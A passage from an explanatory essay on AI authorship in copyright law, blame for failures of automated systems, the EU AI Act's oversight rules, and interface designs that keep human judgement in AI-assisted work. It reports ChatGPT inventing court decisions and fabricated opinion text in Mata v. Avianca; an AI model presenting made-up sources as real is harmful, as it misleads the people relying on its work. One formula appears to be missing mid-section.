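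Other commenters pointed out that artists often leave things to chance. Jackson Pollock could not control exactly where his paint landed, and a wildlife photographer with a fixed camera can't decide when an animal walks past. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours and layers and applied them with his own movements, while the photographer sets the angle and exposure. The Office focuses on how much a person controls the execution, even if the outcome is unpredictable. It accepts that future systems could give users enough control through prompts, but notes that automatic prompt rewriting could reduce that control.

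### When selecting, arranging and editing count

People can still be authors of part of a work that contains AI-generated material. The Office has considered several such cases.

| Work | What the person did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | Combined written text with AI images in a comic | Registered for the text and arrangement, but not the images |
| *Rose Enigma* | Drew a picture and had AI make it look realistic | Registered for the parts of the drawing still visible |
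| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Changed an AI image one area at a time | Registered for the selection and arrangement |
| *Suryast* | Took a photograph and had AI restyle it after van Gogh | Refused |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Wrote hundreds of prompts and edited the chosen image | Refused as a whole |

Kent Keirsey, who heads the AI company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by "inpainting". He marked an area of an AI image, had the program generate new versions of that area, and chose one. He made roughly 35 of these edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025). Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) reports that he spent only 10 minutes on them. The US Copyright Office refused the application in August 2024 but registered the work on 30 January 2025. The registration covers how Keirsey selected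 and arranged the AI-generated pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

Winshel (2025) notes in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* that the final image looks much like the first AI version, and concludes that the threshold for registration is not high. The Office also watched a video of Keirsey at work, so applicants may benefit from recording their process. Keirsey had a commercial interest in the result, because it suggests to Invoke's customers that they can protect what they make with its software.

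Jason Allen put far more effort into *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. He prompted the image generator Midjourney at least 624 times and received four pictures each time. He chose one, asked for variations, chose again, and edited the result in Photoshop. When the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture, he sued. In the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers write that he "supplied ideas and approved the result", and compare him to a collector who gives an artist general directions and reviews several attempts before accepting one.

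Although the Office refused registration, it recognised that Allen had added creative work of his own in Photoshop and offered to consider registering it if he disclaimed the AI-generated material, which he declined to do.

Measuring choice in bits helps explain why Keirsey succeeded with much less work. Allen received at least 2,496 pictures, and picking one of 2,496 equally likely pictures carries about 11 bits. If Keirsey chose among four equally likely versions for each of his 35 edits, his choices carried 70 bits, not counting his decisions about where to edit. The Office does not use this measure, and the figure of four versions per edit is an assumption. But Keirsey could keep most of the picture while he changed one part, whereas Allen could only accept or reject a whole picture.

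This comparison leaves out the work Allen put into his prompts. The government's lawyers say that nothing in the record indicates that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the next one. But Allen may have learned from each result and reworded his request. The lawyers also note that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. People who work that way have more in common with Keirsey than Allen did.

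By the Office's reasoning, a lawyer who picks one of three drafts is no more an author than one who approves the only draft. If she rewrites eight of the draft's 40 sentences, she could at most claim authorship of her own changes. She may still have used a good deal of skill, and a community can value curation as creative work even if copyright law does not protect it.

### What the courts have decided

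The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author of a picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human. It pointed out that many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only for people, such as the rule that copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

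Because Thaler claimed no creative role for himself, the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. *Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) reported in May that both sides had submitted their arguments and were waiting for a ruling. Allen argues that the Office applies a double standard, because it lets photographers benefit from chance. Ankit Sahni, who made *Suryast*, sued on 8 May. His case may be stronger than Allen's, because he started with his own photograph and it's hard to say which part of the picture he should disclaim.

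The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in 2023. As the U.S. Copyright Office describes the case, a man used more than 150 prompts and later adjustments to make an image with the program Stable Diffusion. The court held that these choices reflected his personal expression and made him the author. It agreed with the American courts that an author must be human, but gave his prompts and adjustments much more weight. Its ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

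Under a British statute older than generative AI, when a computer-generated work has no human author, whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" counts as its author. It's unclear how this applies to AI. In the law firm, the author might be whoever set up the drafting program rather than the lawyer who approved the letter.

### The nearest human takes the blame

People can be liable for work they did not write, and others may blame them for events they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the second problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Woods's responsibility-authority double-bind describes that person's position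 before the failure.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators thought the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts blamed them, although the light had misled them.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when the software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone and could probably have prevented the crash, so she deserves some of the blame. But her job was to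 watch for rare failures, and Bainbridge had argued that people can't do that for long.

### Lawyers who signed invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer signed a colleague's brief without checking the cases it cited. The brief was for a passenger suing an airline over a knee injury. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for his research, and several of the court decisions he cited did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it in March 2023.

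The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to provide them. LoDuca filed text that Schwartz had got from ChatGPT, which had made it up. In June, Castel imposed a joint fine of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

Castel accepted that lawyers may use AI, but he applied a federal rule under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. LoDuca could not avoid this duty by trusting a colleague. Castel was punishing more than careless approval, though. He also found that both men had acted in bad faith, partly because of what they did after others questioned the cases.

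The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers must check AI output as closely as the tool and the task require. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. Fewer lawyers than that were punished, because many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, and some judges only gave warnings.

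It's easy to justify blaming a lawyer who approves a draft with a false citation, because she could have looked it up in minutes. It's harder to say how much blame she deserves if the draft omits a service charge and nothing in the text suggests that it's missing.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to ensure that people can actually oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and helping courts interpret the law. The article would not normally cover a private lawyer's drafting program, but it would probably cover a program her firm used to rank job applicants.

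Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A related article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

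The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 makes the designer responsible for much of the work, which partly answers Elish's concern. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias looks weaker, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT gave them faulty advice. Article 14 itself also does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

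In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can point to the official who makes the final decision, and both the agency and the software company avoid harder questions about whether to use the algorithm at all.

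Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and then give the public a say before adopting it. This would be slow and may be excessive for minor uses. Some reviewers improve on a machine's answers, as in the study of bird pictures, but Green's proposal would require an agency to find out whether its own reviewers can.

### Should approval carry so much blame?

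A lawyer who only approved a letter can therefore be fully liable for it without getting credit as its author. An editor who approves a libellous article can likewise be liable without having written any of it. The rules on authorship and liability don't contradict each other, because copyright encourages people to create new work, while liability compensates people for harm and gives others a reason to prevent it.

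Someone also has to answer to the client, and a program can't pay compensation. The lawyer is the last person who can stop the letter, by refusing to sign it. If her signature carried no risk, she would have less reason to read the letter.

In practice, refusing may be almost impossible. Suppose she receives 100 letters a day and needs 20 minutes to check each one against the lease. In eight hours she can check 24. If she refuses to sign the other 76, clients will wait, and the firm may replace her with someone who approves letters faster. Making her liable gives her a strong reason to check every letter but not enough time to do it, while the partner who set the workload may escape blame.

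These objections are mainly a reason to hold the firm liable too, as Castel did, since the firm chooses the program and sets the workload. The client could then claim the full loss from the firm without working out who caused the error. Within the firm, the lawyer should bear more of the blame if she had time to check the letter and didn't, and less if nobody in her position could have checked it.

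## Interfaces that leave the judgement with the person

A lawyer who is liable for her letters has a reason to check them, but her firm usually chooses the interface she checks them in. Researchers have built several interfaces in which the person does more than approve a finished answer. The table applies their designs to the lawyer's work.

| Design | What the lawyer does | What the program does |
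|---|---|---|
| Critiquing | Drafts the letter | Comments on her draft |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Decides whether the client can leave | Lists evidence for and against each answer |
| Cognitive forcing | Commits to an answer, then compares | Holds back its own answer until she has done so |
| Provocation | Writes and revises | Questions her assumptions |
| Metacognitive scaffold | Sets the letter's aim and parts | Prompts her for these, then drafts |
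| Plan review | Corrects or approves a plan | Proposes the plan and carries it out |

### Comments on the person's own answer

A technical report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes a critiquing system as software that takes a problem and the user's partial or final solution and returns a critique. Such a system can work with limited knowledge, so it suits open-ended work, where nobody can put everything relevant into a program, and people who want to make the decision themselves.

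Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing system for medical technologists in blood banks, who have to work out before a transfusion which antibodies in a patient's blood could attack the donor's. One group solved four cases with the system's critiques, and another solved them without any decision support. The group with the system misdiagnosed less often, and chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 200,000 times.

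That is strong evidence that the system helped, although a probability doesn't measure how many errors it prevented. The control group had no help, so we also can't tell from the comparison whether critiques work better than a proposed answer. Philip Smith, who worked on this system, had also worked on the flight-planning study in which some pilots took the computer's poor route.

Critiquing has the advantage that the lawyer thinks about the case before she sees the program's comments. If she forgets the service charge, the program may point it out, and she may remember it even if the program has no information about it. She also keeps practising. But she has to write the letter, so the firm loses most of the time that a drafting program would save.

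### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposes a design in which the person chooses what to consider and the machine supplies evidence. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller calls the second approach "evaluative AI" and recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when there is time to explore.

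One of his reasons is that explaining a recommendation often fails to help. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) cite studies in which people accepted a machine's recommendation more often when it came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong. This made people more accurate when the machine was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI with a method called weight of evidence. For a possible answer *h* and a piece of evidence *x*, the weight is

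log [ probability of *x* if *h* is true / probability of *x* if *h* is false ].

This is the logarithm of the evidence ratio that a reviewer needs when deciding whether to reject a letter. Suppose new buildings are four times as common among expensive houses as among others, and poor locations are half as common. With logarithms to base 2, the weights for "expensive" are +2 and −1. They add up to +1, so the two facts together double the odds that the house is expensive.

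In two experiments, members of the public judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about the house, such as its age, location and number of fireplaces. One group also saw the machine's prediction and the evidence behind it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The third group made more accurate decisions than the other two. It followed wrong predictions less often than the first group, but also rejected correct ones slightly more often.

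These participants may have been less independent of the machine than the design suggests. The three prices were equally common in the data, so anyone who added up the weights for each price could roughly work out the machine's prediction. Participants also relied more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge. The machine still determined what counted as evidence. Similarly, a program that lists the arguments about a lease might leave out what the client said on the phone.

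A person with relevant knowledge can disregard irrelevant evidence that an interface presents. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer. In an example from Le and colleagues, dense hair in a picture of the skin might carry a heavy weight. A doctor who knows that hair is irrelevant would ignore it, but a layperson might not.

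Evaluative AI also takes more effort to use, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster, but nobody in the audience had a queue of cases to get through.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

People who have used a demanding design tend to like it less. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues published an influential test of "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they can rely on a machine. In one version, participants had to decide before they saw the recommendation and could then change their minds. In others, they had to request the recommendation or wait 30 seconds for it. According to Miller, forcing made people somewhat less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but their overall performance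 did not improve significantly. Participants liked the forcing designs least, although these did most to reduce overreliance.

Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. Le and colleagues cite studies of radiologists who used an AI's advice less after judging an X-ray themselves, even though the AI was more accurate. Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance in pooled experiments, among many people who answered before seeing the machine's answer.

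Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions on a newer kind of output, a plan of a few steps and a draft based on it. The 214 participants received these when they clicked a button for help with a writing task. Three of the five plans had a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the forcing questions, rated it again and wrote feedback.

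One group had to pick a step and work out what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Asking both questions was no improvement and may have been worse. Yet participants considered the "what if" question more helpful.

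A firm that chose between these questions by surveying its lawyers would therefore probably pick the less effective one. The finding may depend on the particular errors used, since each type of error appeared in only one task. Wrong assumptions may also be easier to find in some plans than in others.

### Reviewing plans instead of actions

Plans also give people a better point at which to intervene. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected plans far more often than single actions, perhaps because a plan shows them what the agent is trying to do. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' tasks, the plan had six steps, while the draft was a 521-word summary of 971 words of product reviews. If the lawyer reads "Step 2: confirm that the client owes no rent", she may remember the service charge before the program has written anything.

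Approving a sound plan does not ensure that the program carries it out properly. Ghosh and colleagues made every draft match its plan, so their experiment did not test this. A lawyer would still have to check whether the program had counted the service charge as rent.

She could also delegate only some parts of the work. In *Augmenting Expert Cognition in the Age of Generative AI*, Siu and Fok (2025) studied people writing academic survey articles and people making sense of business documents. Experts welcomed help with repetitive searching but wanted to keep the synthesis and interpretation for themselves. Siu and Fok suggest that what a system takes over should depend on the user's expertise. In the law firm, the program might give an experienced lawyer a list of every clause about payments, while a trainee would have to find the clauses herself and then compare her list with the program's.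 The study shows what experts prefer, which may not be what improves their work.

Tools can also make checking faster. Sarkar (2024), in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, mentions language models that cite source text a reader can verify, and research on "co-audit" tools, which help people double-check what AI generates. Suppose each sentence in the lawyer's letter linked to the lease clause it relied on, and this cut the time for a proper check from 20 minutes to five. She could then check 96 letters in an eight-hour day instead of 24. Links can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link, so the program could also highlight lease clauses that no sentence in the letter relies on.

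### Questions that provoke thought

Sarkar's main proposal is that AI should sometimes act as a "provocateur" that criticises a person's work instead of doing it. In one example, a professor of American history asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. It replied that the general consensus saw Jefferson as complex and contradictory. That answer contains no obvious error, but a trained historian would want to know who formed this consensus, from which sources, and what other accounts exist. Sarkar would like the chatbot to raise such questions itself, or to answer with a map of the arguments on each side.

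The essay is a proposal and reports no experiment. Sarkar cites earlier education research in which software that periodically posed critical questions produced lasting improvements in students' reading comprehension. But Sarkar notes that classroom results may not carry over to professional work, accepts that constant criticism would frustrate people, and leaves open how many provocations a program should show and when.

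### Help with setting the task

A less confrontational approach is to help people think about the task before the machine starts. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which grew out of a research workshop, associates a higher risk of overreliance with reasoning backward from a solution an AI has already produced than with reasoning forward towards one.

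Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested this approach in an experiment. A metacognitive scaffold is temporary support for thinking about one's own thinking. The 297 participants each wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working for a client. About half, chosen at random, had the scaffold for the first brief. After they typed a request, a panel prompted them for the message, the reader, the outcome they wanted and the scope. A second panel then offered ways to analyse and structure the brief. The others had an ordinary chat window beside their document. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief.

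| | With scaffold | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load during first brief (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Clarity and structure of prompts for second brief (0–39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled the first brief's topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |

An AI judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. Briefs written with the scaffold scored 0.09 points higher on average, or 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical one would score higher than about 61 percent of those written without it. On the second brief, the same people still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. Human raters, who scored 107 of the briefs, found a larger advantage of about 0.44 points on the first brief and 0.43 on the second. However, they saw the original formatting, and the scaffold had led people to use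 more headings.

The gain in quality is small for an extra 11 minutes, though the time might be worthwhile if the better prompting lasted. We can't tell whether it did, because both briefs came from the same session. The results on memory are less certain, since only 159 people returned and they had to remember only what the brief was about.

People with the scaffold rated the AI as less helpful, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and felt slightly less in control, even though the design gives them more decisions. The AI had generated the options in the panels, so a lawyer who picks an aim from the list is choosing only among aims the program generated. Kewenig and colleagues planted no errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scaffold would help anyone notice a faulty letter. Sarkar worked on both this study and the one about plans, so the evidence for these newer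 designs comes largely from one group at Microsoft.

### Will people put up with the friction?

Kewenig and colleagues expect people to decline a tool that feels less helpful if they can. In their second task, 40 percent of participants pasted in much of the task's wording as their prompt, despite a £20 bonus for the best briefs. Among those who had just used the scaffold, 37 percent did so.

A firm could make the extra steps compulsory, but lawyers under pressure would probably click through them. It seems better to slow people down only where the program is more likely to be wrong. Suppose, as before, that the drafting program gets 97 percent of ordinary leases right but only 60 percent of those with a disputed payment, and that one lease in 20 has such a dispute. In 100 letters, we would expect about three errors among the 95 ordinary leases and two among the five disputed ones. If the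 lawyer needs five minutes to write down her own answer first, doing so for every letter would take more than eight hours. Doing it only for the disputed leases would take 25 minutes and cover about 40 percent of the faulty letters.

This approach is close to Horvitz's reasoning about when a machine should interrupt. It works only if the firm can identify the disputed leases without the program that misreads them, for example by asking every client whether they have withheld any payment.

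### What happens as machines improve

A more accurate machine makes some of these designs less useful. Suppose a design lowers the share of wrong answers that people follow by *x*, but raises the share of right answers that they reject by *y*, as evaluative AI did to a small extent. If the machine's accuracy is *a*, the design changes people's accuracy on yes-or-no questions by

Critiquing may hold up better, because a better model can also make better comments. But if the model becomes better at legal work than the person whose drafts it critiques, a firm that cares only about accuracy would let it write the letter. The firm would then need another reason to use the model only for critiquing, such as training its lawyers.

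Designs that draw out what the person wants would lose less of their value if the machine made fewer errors. Even a very capable program can't know that the client hopes to rent from the same landlord again unless somebody mentions it. Kewenig and colleagues argue that setting the task will matter more as agents take more steps from a single instruction. That seems plausible, but a capable agent might ask the right questions without a separate scaffold.

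### A year in a cancer clinic

All the experiments described here used set tasks, and most participants had no professional stake in the result. Evidence from real work is scarcer. Anthropic's figures on plans come from real use, but don't show whether users were right to reject the plans. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a design in a workplace. It is a year-long study of 42 staff in radiation oncology, which treats cancer with radiation, at a hospital system with five sites.

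The hospital had introduced software that proposes a plan for each patient's radiation doses, which clinicians can adjust. Planning became 15 percent faster, but after a few months some clinicians worried that they were approving plans too quickly, and one senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." A specialist who used to prepare three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the software's.

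In response, the researchers added a display showing what colleagues had done with earlier plans, when and why. It could include facts the software did not have, such as visa limits that affect which treatments a foreign patient can have. Staff said that seeing colleagues override the software helped them judge when to trust it and made them notice their own quick approvals. Only clinicians could see the records, to keep them from being used for surveillance.

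The study used interviews, workshops and observation. It had no comparison group and did not measure whether the display led staff to catch more poor plans, so it mainly shows that busy specialists found this kind of friction acceptable and useful. Staff had asked for a remedy and helped design it, which may explain why they liked it more than Buçinca's participants liked theirs.

Some had also invented their own. One made a plan without AI every week to stay in practice. A physicist started a weekly bet in which the team predicted the software's plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. Like cognitive forcing, the bet made people commit to an answer before they saw the software's, though they took part by choice. But it rewarded them for predicting the software's plan, which may not be the best one for the patient.
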